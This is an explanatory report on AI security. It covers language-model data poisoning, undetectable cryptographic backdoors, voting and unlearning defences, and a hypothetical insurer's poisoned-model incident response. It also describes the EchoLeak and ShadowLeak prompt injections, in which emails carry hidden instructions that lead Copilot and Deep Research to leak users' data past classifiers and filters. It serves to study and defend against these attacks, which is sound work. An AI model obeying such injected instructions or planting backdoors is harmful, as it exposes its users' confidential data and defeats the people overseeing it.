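Earlier experiments with language models measured how much text an attacker needs to poison as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether that percentage determines whether an attack succeeds. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

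The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each standard run used about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. The researchers ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

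The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues gave it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how improbable its output was. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 produced an increase of over 200 at every model size, while the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

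The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000. The table compares these 250 documents with how many of the same length would make up 0.1% of the standard training set.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
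| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

An attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, so the extra clean text in a larger training set doesn't dilute the poison enough to matter. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning more from each example. A larger training set may even help the attacker, because it draws on more websites where the 250 documents could be planted. If the attacker had to poison a constant percentage instead, the number of documents would grow with the training set. Its size would then give developers some protection, since few people could slip 155,000 documents into a dataset unnoticed.

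The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. Whether the attack worked again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This is closer to the situation of an ordinary company, which is far more likely to adapt a language model than to train one from scratch.

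The experiment has important limits. Producing gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to most attackers, and Anthropic describes the behaviours in the study as low-stakes. The largest model tested was small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive later training on example answers and human judgements. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, which announced the results, suggests only that poisoning "may be easier than previously believed".

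There is some reason to doubt that 250 documents are enough for more serious behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) took models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters through the later stages of training. Some backdoors survived, but those that used only 250 documents had a success rate of zero after every later stage, even when the measure allowed 32 attempts. The later training may have removed those backdoors, or 250 documents may never have planted them. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because each test was run only once and the backdoor wasn't the gibberish one. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives different scaling rules for different training conditions, so the number of documents needed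 may not be nearly constant in all of them.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimated that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training text after crawling and filtering. To place 250 documents, the attacker would have to post on about 250 / 0.0013, or 190,000 pages. The paper allows for a range of 100,000 to a million, which is feasible with automated commenting software. Hashes wouldn't help, because the comments would already be on the pages when the archive copied them.

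### Backdoors that an auditor can't find

So far the attacker has supplied only data. Suppose instead that the insurer pays a contractor to train its photo model. The contractor might deliver a model with a backdoor and keep a secret key that lets it alter any photograph slightly to get whatever verdict it wants. The insurer could examine the model before using it, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves, using two different constructions, that such an examination can fail no matter how clever the auditor is.

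One backdoor works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The contractor builds a check into the model that treats part of each photograph as the message and another part, such as the faintest bits of certain pixels, as the signature. An ordinary photograph has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the model classifies it as usual. When the contractor writes a valid signature into those bits, the check overrides the usual classification.

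An auditor who sends in test photographs can't detect the alteration, because finding even one photograph on which the altered model differs from the original would mean forging a digital signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to calculate but hard to reverse) exist, as does most of modern cryptography. An auditor who can read the model's parameters might notice that it contains a signature check, but still couldn't produce a photograph that triggers it.

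The other construction withstands even an auditor who has all the parameters and all the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model called random Fourier features, which passes an input *x* through many random waves and learns only how much weight to give each one:

answer = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*))

An honest contractor draws each list of numbers *gᵢ* from a normal distribution, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but hides a secret direction. Adding a small change along that direction to the input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, and the answer flips. The contractor can otherwise follow the agreed training method exactly and leave the insurer's data unchanged.

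An auditor could tell the two distributions apart only by solving a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe this problem has no efficient solution, and they base some of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers on it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for neural networks with one hidden layer, which depends on a different unproven assumption. Using either backdoor makes it less secret, because anyone who has both the original and the altered photograph can subtract one from the other and recover the key.

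The insurer therefore can't rule out backdoors in a supplied model by testing it, however many good results it collects. For some models, it can't rule them out by reading the parameters either. The insurer could ask the contractor for a mathematical proof that it carried out the training correctly. But the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it would take far more computing than the training itself. The proof also wouldn't help if the contractor had been hired to design the training method.

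Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest a way to make a backdoor useless without finding it, using a form of randomized smoothing. This works as long as the noise is larger than the contractor's change, but a contractor who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change. Further training may not help, since a contractor can build the signature backdoor to survive it.

Real backdoors may still be detectable. The proof against an auditor with full access covers only simple models, and Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It is not yet known whether it extends to the deep networks companies use. An audit is still worth doing, because most attackers will be less careful than the contractor in the proof. But a clean result can't replace trust in the supplier, and the supply chain outcomes under Govern matter more for models than for software an analyst can take apart.

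Someone who can only poison the data has less power than the contractor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned examples can't have this kind of protection. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can train a detector for it in the same way. If the trigger follows a rule that is too hard to learn, the attacker's model won't learn it either.

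Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers defined by arithmetic on a list of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models did no better than guessing.

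However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an insurer that has never noticed anything odd about cars with a certain bumper sticker has none to learn from. The proof also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised, so it doesn't cover every clean-label attack.

### Voting across separate parts of the data

A defender can also accept that some of the data is poisoned and limit the harm it does. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to guarantee such a limit. Their method divides the training data into *k* parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote on every new input. Since each item belongs to only one part, a poisoned item can corrupt only one model and change only one vote.

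A hash assigns each item to a part of the dataset. It is used here for sorting, not as a security check, and it must depend only on the item itself. Otherwise an attacker could add one photograph and move thousands of others into different parts, changing many models at once.

Suppose the insurer trains 1,000 models in this way and gives them three possible verdicts: "repair", "write off" and "send an assessor". For one photograph, 700 models vote "repair", 200 vote "write off" and 100 vote "send an assessor". A fraudster wants "write off" to win. At worst, each poisoned photograph turns one "repair" vote into a "write off" vote, which narrows the gap of 500 by two. After 250 poisoned photographs the vote is tied at 450 each. In general, the number of poisoned items that the vote can tolerate is about

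(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

The exact figure in the example is 250 or 249 photographs added or removed by the fraudster, depending on which verdict wins a tie. Altering an existing photograph counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers only about 125 alterations. The guarantee holds however cleverly the fraudster designs the poison, as with other certified defences.

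According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. If the 700 to 200 vote were about a car with the suspicious sticker, the insurer would know that no set of 249 added photographs could have caused the verdict. But it wouldn't know how many poisoned photographs it had, and a patient fraud ring could file more than 250 claims.

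The method greatly reduces accuracy because each model is trained on so little data. If the insurer divides its 50,000 photographs among 1,000 models, each one learns from only 50. Levine and Feizi report the effect on two standard image collections. The last column shows how many images could be added or removed with the vote still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned items tolerated |
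|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

The method works well on digits because they are easy enough to learn from a few dozen examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, as many as the insurer has, and an ordinary network classifies it with about 95% accuracy. When 1,000 models vote, the result is right less than half the time, even without an attack. A vote of 700 to 200 would be rare on such a task, because models that are right only 23% of the time seldom agree so strongly. The insurer would also have to run all 1,000 models on every claim.

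Levine and Feizi's second version loses much less accuracy. It trains every model on all the photographs and divides only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, it reached 89% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels. This would suit a company that trusts its photographs but not the people who label them. The insurer has the opposite problem, since its customers supply the photographs and its own assessors supply the labels.

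A much better method may not exist. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, no method can withstand more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. If that is true, voting across parts is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible. An insurer that needed 1,000 photographs to train a decent model could then protect a training set of 50,000 against only a few dozen poisoned ones.

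The method looks impractical for large language models. It can tolerate at most half as many poisoned items as there are models, so withstanding 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model among them would give each about 520 million, less than a twentieth of what Souly and colleagues used for their smallest model in a standard run.

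## Restoring a poisoned model

Training separate models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote protects a company only if it did this before the data was poisoned. Otherwise, the company may discover the poisoning when the model is already making decisions, and then need to restore a model it can trust. Most of the well-practised routine that security teams use to restore an infected server also works for a poisoned model, but it requires something clean to restore.

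NIST describes the routine in Special Publication (SP) 800-61. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) wrote the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, as a Community Profile of the CSF. They rate how directly each CSF outcome supports incident response, and they add advice. Every outcome under Respond and Recover gets the highest rating.

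### A hypothetical case

Suppose the insurer trains its photo model on 50,000 photographs in January. Every three months it adds about 3,000 photographs from recent claims and retrains the model from scratch. It saves each version of the model along with the photographs and labels used to train it.

In November, an assessor checks a random sample of written-off cars and finds three with only light damage. All three have the same blue bumper sticker. Engineers paste the sticker into 100 photographs of lightly damaged cars, and the model writes off 96 of them, compared with two without the sticker. In the same week, the insurer finds malware on one of its web servers. This case and its numbers are invented.

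### Containment

Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Staff disconnect the server or move it to an isolated network, and antivirus software may quarantine the malware automatically. Staff also have to check whether the attacker has reached other machines.

The model is easier to contain because it can't spread to other machines. The insurer can switch it off and send every claim to an assessor, but at 100,000 claims a year, that is nearly 2,000 a week. The insurer may prefer a temporary workaround that sends assessors only the claims for cars with the sticker. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure has to last. The workaround is fine for a few days, but it covers only the trigger the engineers know about.

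The engineers also have to cancel the next round of training, which would include any poisoned photographs that have arrived since October. They also need to look for other models that the insurer adapted from this one or trained on its outputs, since those may have picked up the same behaviour.

In either incident, the insurer could watch the attacker before responding. Nelson and colleagues warn that waiting can be dangerous, because an attacker who is still inside may break into more systems, and they advise consulting the legal department first. Watching the fraudsters is less risky, because once assessors are judging the photographs, the insurer can keep accepting suspicious claims without paying them and learn which garages and customers are involved.

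### Investigation

On the server, investigators try to establish how the attacker got in and what they did, in what order. They collect indicators of compromise (traces such as the malware's hash or the internet address it contacts) and search every other machine for them. Nelson and colleagues say that estimating an incident's size is one of the most challenging parts of the work, and warn that a superficial search can leave the attacker active on machines nobody checked.

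The insurer can search for a similar trace, the sticker. The engineers find it in 140 training photographs, all from claims filed since January. Each photograph shows a genuine wreck that an assessor had correctly labelled "write off". The fraudsters had put the sticker on these cars and let the insurer's own staff supply the labels.

To help date the attack, the engineers give each saved version of the model the same 100 photographs of lightly damaged cars with the sticker added.

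| Version | Training photographs | Photographs with the sticker | Test cars written off |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50,000 | 0 | 2 of 100 |
| April | 53,000 | 30 | 3 of 100 |
| July | 56,000 | 85 | 41 of 100 |
| October | 59,000 | 140 | 96 of 100 |

The April model passes the test although its training data already contained 30 poisoned photographs. That was too few to have an effect, just as 100 poisoned documents were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. So the insurer could put the April model back into service, but it would have to remove those 30 photographs before it could safely reuse the April data to train a new model. If they stayed in, the fraudsters would need fewer new photographs to bring the backdoor back.

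The insurer can also measure the damage more easily than Equifax could. A saved classifier gives the same result for the same photograph every time, so the engineers can rerun all the past claims with the sticker painted out and see which results change. Investigators often can't do this with language models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a 2026 NIST workshop pointed out that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

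Searching for the sticker won't find poison that uses a different trigger, or photographs with alterations too faint to see. The engineers could instead start from a wrong verdict and work backwards. *Delta-Influence* (2024) does this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The engineers could take one of the three wrongly written-off cars and look for the training photographs that contributed most to the verdict. But this requires a known wrong verdict, and they have none for a trigger that nobody has noticed.

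### What a saved version can restore

Recovering the server usually means restoring it from a clean backup, replacing altered files, installing patches and changing passwords. Under outcome RC.RP-03 of the CSF, staff verify a backup before restoring from it, and Nelson and colleagues recommend checking it for corrupted files and indicators of compromise.

A saved model is a file, so the insurer can back it up like any other. The insurer can use a hash to confirm that nobody has changed the file since January, but not that the model was sound in January, because that depends on its training data. The insurer therefore also needs dated copies of the training data, code and settings. The table compares the insurer's options in different circumstances.

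| Circumstances | Infected server | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| A saved version predates the attack | Restore it | Restore the model, and retrain once the newer data is clean |
| The attack predates every saved version | Reinstall the original software and rebuild | Clean the old data or collect new data |
| Nobody can tell which parts are affected | Wipe the machine and rebuild | Retraining on the same data may bring the backdoor back |
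| A supplier provided it | Install the supplier's corrected version | Ask the supplier to retrain, or change supplier |

In the invented case, shown in the first row, a backup works about as well for the model as for the server. The insurer can have the January or April model running within hours, but it loses whatever the model learned from newer claims. That loss may matter if many customers have started driving a new kind of car.

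The assumption that a team can restore a known good state starts to fail in the second and third rows. If every backup of the server contains the malware, the insurer can still get clean copies of the operating system and web software from their publishers, but nobody else has a clean copy of the photo model. If the fraudsters had started filing claims years before January, their photographs would be among the original 50,000, and every version since then could contain the backdoor.

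The insurer could collect new data, but at 3,000 photographs a quarter, it would take more than four years to replace the 50,000. It would also have to check the new photographs more carefully than it checked the old ones.

### Retraining, in whole or in part

If the engineers know every poisoned photograph, they can delete them all and train a new model on the rest, so that it learns nothing from the poisoned ones. This is a small job for the insurer, which already retrains its model four times a year. Retraining a large language model would be an enormous job. Removing 250 poisoned documents from the largest model tested by Souly and colleagues would mean processing almost all of its 260 billion training tokens again.

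Retraining is less reliable when engineers have found only some of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that the remaining poisoned items can teach the trigger to the new model. Methods developed for privacy don't face this difficulty, because someone who asks a company to erase their data can identify it.

The finding that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of documents makes a partial clean-up look even less useful. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents like those in the 250-document experiment and the developer found three quarters of them, the remaining 250 would still be enough. The developer would have to find 90% to get down to 100, the number at which the attack failed. An attacker can therefore prepare for a clean-up by planting several times as many documents as the backdoor requires.

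Sharded training, which Bourtoule and others proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), is designed to reduce the computation needed to retrain after deleting data. Like the voting method of Levine and Feizi, it combines the answers of models trained on separate parts of the data, here called shards. To remove one photograph, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it. If the company also saves each model at several points during training, it can return to the last save before the photograph was used and repeat only the training after that point.

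With 20 shards, deleting one photograph takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. Poisoned photographs come in groups, however. If *r* of them fall at random among *S* shards, the number of models to retrain is on average

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*r*)

For 10 poisoned photographs and 20 shards, this gives about 8 models to retrain. For the insurer's 140 photographs, it gives practically all 20, so random sharding would save the insurer almost no retraining.

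The insurer would do much better to assign photographs to shards by date. It could split the original 50,000 among 17 shards and give each later quarter a shard of its own. All 140 poisoned photographs would then be in three shards, so the engineers would have to retrain only three models. The other 17 models would have outvoted those three on many claims before anyone noticed the sticker. But the insurer would have to choose this arrangement before the attack, and patient fraudsters could spread their claims over several years. The insurer would also lose accuracy, as with the voting method, because each model learns from far fewer photographs.

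### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular training examples by adjusting the trained model. *Delta-Influence* describes the goal as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without those examples. Cao and Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015, and interest grew with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which includes a "right to be forgotten".

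Ordinary training changes the parameters θ in the direction that lowers the loss on each example. One of the simplest ways to unlearn an example (*x*, *y*) is to take small steps of size η in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ + η ∇*L*(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*)

Engineers usually continue ordinary training on clean examples at the same time, so that the model doesn't get worse at everything else.

This is a poor fit for the insurer's problem. The 140 photographs show real wrecks with correct labels, so raising the loss on them trains the model to classify these wrecks as worth repairing. The model might learn to ignore the sticker or to misjudge similar wrecks that have no sticker, and nothing in the formula specifies which outcome the engineers want.

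The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls unlearning an intuitive way to recover a model once someone has identified the poisoned data. The same year, Pawelczyk and others tested the idea in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* and found that approximate unlearning methods did not remove the poison's effects.

Other results are more mixed. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on a common image network trained on CIFAR-10, where the tester knew exactly which items were poisoned. One attack mislabeled 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set, and another mislabeled 5,000. One method, PGU, could no longer maintain the network's ordinary accuracy with 5,000 mislabeled images. *MUBox* concludes that success varies significantly with the type and setting of the attack. A company cleaning up a poisoned model usually won't know those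 details, and it won't have a complete list of the poisoned items either.

Schoepf and Foster designed their method for a company that has only an incomplete list of the poisoned data. They modified an earlier technique, SSD, to make it less sensitive to outliers. SSD weakens the parameters that matter most to the data being forgotten. Their version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would still get about 1,400 more of them wrong if accuracy fell by 1.41 points, so restoring the April model might be the better choice.

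Attackers can also interfere with unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who contribute data chosen to make the unlearning program run much more slowly, then ask the company to delete the data.

### Further training and defensive backdoors

A company could train the model further on good examples instead of directly editing the parameters behind the backdoor, hoping that the new training will overwrite the old behaviour. Developers already train language models this way to refuse harmful requests and give useful answers. But Hubinger and others found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors can persist through such safety training.

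This is to be expected, because training corrects the errors a model makes on the training examples, and a backdoor causes none unless the trigger is present. If no example contains the trigger, the backdoor doesn't add to the loss, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to unlearn it. Once the insurer knows about the sticker, it can add photographs of lightly damaged cars with the sticker, labeled "repair", to the training data. That should weaken this backdoor, but it does nothing about a trigger the insurer hasn't found.

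In the poisoning experiments on language models, clean training weakened or disabled some of the backdoors, but a company that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the training worked on its own model.

Two papers from 2026 study a way of removing a backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, then trains the model to forget it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others the defender doesn't know about.

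*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured each step in 115 experiments on language models fine-tuned to carry out tasks as agents. Planting the defensive backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it then removed almost all the others. No original backdoor persisted when its trigger was of the same type as the defender's, so it helps the defender to guess the type correctly.

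The defence worked less well when a model contained several backdoors. With up to four in one model, planting the defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Removing one backdoor that the defender already knew about also removed 52 of the 60 others that shared a model with it. The other eight survived, and a real company would not have known they were there. The experiments also showed that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, so a model that behaves well after treatment may still recognise the trigger.

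Both papers study language models, so the insurer can't judge from their figures how well the procedure would work on photographs. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* also acknowledges that attackers could design backdoors whose effects inside the model are very different from those of the backdoors defenders usually plant. Defences against adversarial inputs often looked good until somebody designed an attack to defeat them, and these procedures still need many more tests against attacks designed to defeat them.

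### Checking the restored model and reporting the incident

Nelson and colleagues recommend checking a restored server for indicators of compromise and fixing the root causes of the incident before the server goes back online. If the attacker used an unpatched flaw, staff patch it. For the photo model, the root cause is that anyone who files a claim can add to the training data. If the insurer retrains the model but keeps collecting photographs in the same way, the fraudsters can start again with a different sticker. The insurer could train only on photographs of cars that an assessor has seen in person, and limit how many photographs it accepts from any one garage.

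Staff can compare the server's programs with the publishers' originals, but the insurer has no original for its new model, so it has to rely on tests. It can repeat the sticker test and have assessors check a random sample of verdicts. If the fraudsters had used a second trigger in 50 of 30,000 write-offs, assessors checking 300 at random would miss all 50 about 60% of the time. The insurer would do better to concentrate the checks on expensive claims and on garages that send in an unusual number of write-offs.

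The reporting duties are similar in principle. Nelson and colleagues advise companies to write an after-action report and to notify the police, regulators and affected third parties as the law, contracts and their own plans require. They also encourage companies to share information voluntarily. An indicator from the server, such as the malware's hash, is immediately useful to any company that might have the same malware.

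Knowing about the sticker is less useful to other insurers, because it probably has no effect on a model trained on different photographs. They would learn more from the method the fraudsters used and, where the law allows, from the names of the garages. If the poison had been in a public dataset, a list of the poisoned items would help everyone who had trained a model on that dataset. The insurer would also have to warn any company that had adapted its model.

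### How NIST is revising SP 800-61

The previous revision of SP 800-61, from 2012, gave much more detailed instructions than the current one and treated incident response as a separate job for a separate team. Incidents were relatively rare then, and a team could usually finish handling one within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months. They dropped the detailed instructions because techniques change too often and differ too much between organisations for one fixed document to cover them.

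Revision 3 therefore already fits the poisoned model in the same way the CSF does. Its advice to restore from clean backups and check them first is sound for the insurer, but it offers no method for finding out whether a set of photographs is clean.

In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a presentation at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, Nelson (2026) asked which actual incidents would justify new guidance. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed treating two kinds of incident separately. "AI Under Attack" covers attempts to compromise the security of an AI system, such as data poisoning. The other covers harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a criminal getting help from a model or a model inventing facts.

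NIST later published a report on the workshop, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a 2026 executive order directed US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Related guidance would cover incidents involving training data, models and the AI supply chain, but NIST has set no deadlines.

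Some of the planned work would help a company in the insurer's position. MeriTalk reports that NIST may extend its advice on keeping logs to cover events in a model's lifecycle and the origin of its data. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants also stressed the need for detailed records of models, data sources and outside suppliers. Without such records, the insurer couldn't have dated the attack. Participants wanted contracts to specify what evidence a supplier must provide after an incident, which matters most to companies that buy a model and never see its training data.

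The National Law Review reports that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA also published voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents in which an AI system is the source of the problem rather than the target.

Responders often have to start work before they know whether they are dealing with an attack or a malfunction. The insurer's first evidence was three lightly damaged cars that the model had classed as write-offs, which looked like a malfunction until somebody tested the sticker. If the insurer had treated them as ordinary errors, it might have corrected the three assessments, added the photographs to the training data and deleted the old versions of the model. It makes sense to treat attacks and malfunctions separately, because an attacker may adapt to the response and a faulty model won't, but both parts of the new guidance would need to begin with the same instruction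 to preserve the model, its data and its earlier versions.

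## EchoLeak: a prompt injection handled as a software flaw

In January 2025, researchers privately told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw they had found in its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft thus got an earlier warning than the insurer, which discovered its backdoor only after the model had written off three lightly damaged cars. When the researchers told the public in June, Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, and it had an official number and a severity score. Security teams hope every software flaw will be handled this way, but EchoLeak was a prompt injection, and nobody knows how to fix prompt injection in general.

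### What an attacker could obtain

Copilot works inside Office programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks a question, it searches the emails, files and chats that the employee has permission to open and picks out what seems relevant. A language model then reads this material and the question and writes an answer. Only employees can use their company's Copilot, but anyone can send them an email, and Copilot may pick out that email when it searches.

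*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim Security attacked Copilot by sending an employee an email containing instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover, the model read the instructions and followed them. It put sensitive information into its answer in a form that made the employee's browser send it to the attacker. The attacker could obtain anything the model was reading, including the employee's chat history with Copilot and any company documents it had fetched. The researchers called the flaw "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything.

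*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three defenses Microsoft had in place for Copilot against attacks like this: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that limited which websites the page could contact. The attack got past all of them. The filter and the browser policy had ordinary software flaws, of a kind programmers have been fixing for decades. The classifier, by contrast, missed the email because the text never mentioned AI and read like a normal request to the recipient, so there was little to mark it as hostile.

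### The report, the score and the fix

Microsoft took about five months to resolve the problem. The Decoder reports that Microsoft released a first fix in April, that new problems came up in May, and that Aim did not disclose the flaw publicly until Microsoft had resolved those too. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install.

GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 with two severity scores. Both use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, or "critical", and NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or "high".

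Microsoft and NIST agreed that an attacker could work over a network, needed no account and no help from the user, and could expose a lot of confidential information. They disagreed about whether the attack could also alter information, and whether the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component. CVSS adds a score for how easy the attack is to a score for its impact, and multiplies the total by 1.08 if the harm does spread:

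NIST: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

Neither answer is obviously wrong. It is fairly clear where a database server ends, but Copilot is designed to read an employee's mail, files and chats, so it is hard to say whether those are part of the vulnerable component or outside it.

The weakness was also hard to classify. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the record, classes EchoLeak as command injection, while the GCVE record now uses the broader category of injection. That category's definition refers to a failure to neutralise "special elements", such as a quotation mark that a program might read as the end of a piece of data. A programmer can list such characters and remove them, but the instructions used against Copilot were ordinary English sentences.

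Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had dealt with it before it affected any customers, and Aim knew of no victims. As of 14 June, three days after the announcement, CISA had recorded no exploitation. These statements are plausible, but outsiders can't easily check them because Microsoft runs the service. The attack could also stop Copilot from naming the malicious email as a source, so a victim would have had little reason to complain.

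Judged as a single flaw, EchoLeak was handled well. Reddy and Gujral could also match each step of the attack to controls in SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue, including input validation, least privilege and boundary protection. The categories fit a prompt injection as easily as they fit the Equifax breach.

### The same flaw in other products

EchoLeak wasn't the first flaw of its kind, even in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. There too, an email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the user's inbox, but the user had to click a link before the information left the company. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known use of prompt injection for actual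 data theft from a working product. Given the earlier Copilot flaw, it is easier to defend Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was the first such attack to need no particular action from the user.

Similar flaws kept appearing after the fix. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions could make the tool search for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker. Researchers reported it in June 2025, the same month Aim announced EchoLeak, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. OpenAI's servers sent the data, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected the leak.

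In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed another information leak in Copilot. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) gives it the same score as EchoLeak, 9.3, and likewise describes it as a command injection that lets an attacker obtain information over a network. The description is too short to show whether a prompt injection caused the leak.

Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak blocked one way to get data out of Copilot, but unlike the patch for Struts, it did not remove the underlying weakness, so the model can still treat a stranger's text as an instruction.

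### Why a database can be fixed and a language model can't

SQL injection was once as common as prompt injection is now, and programmers learned to prevent it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that it is dangerous to expect the same for prompt injection.

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. When the insurer's website asks for a surname, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and sends the surname separately. The database never treats the surname as part of the command, so if an attacker types a command into the field, the database stores that text as a surname.

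A language model has no separate place for data such as a surname. It receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. A developer can put markers around an email and tell the model to treat everything between them as information only, but the markers and the warning are part of the same sequence, so they make the right behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. David C gives the example of an employer who asks a model to score job applications. An applicant can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

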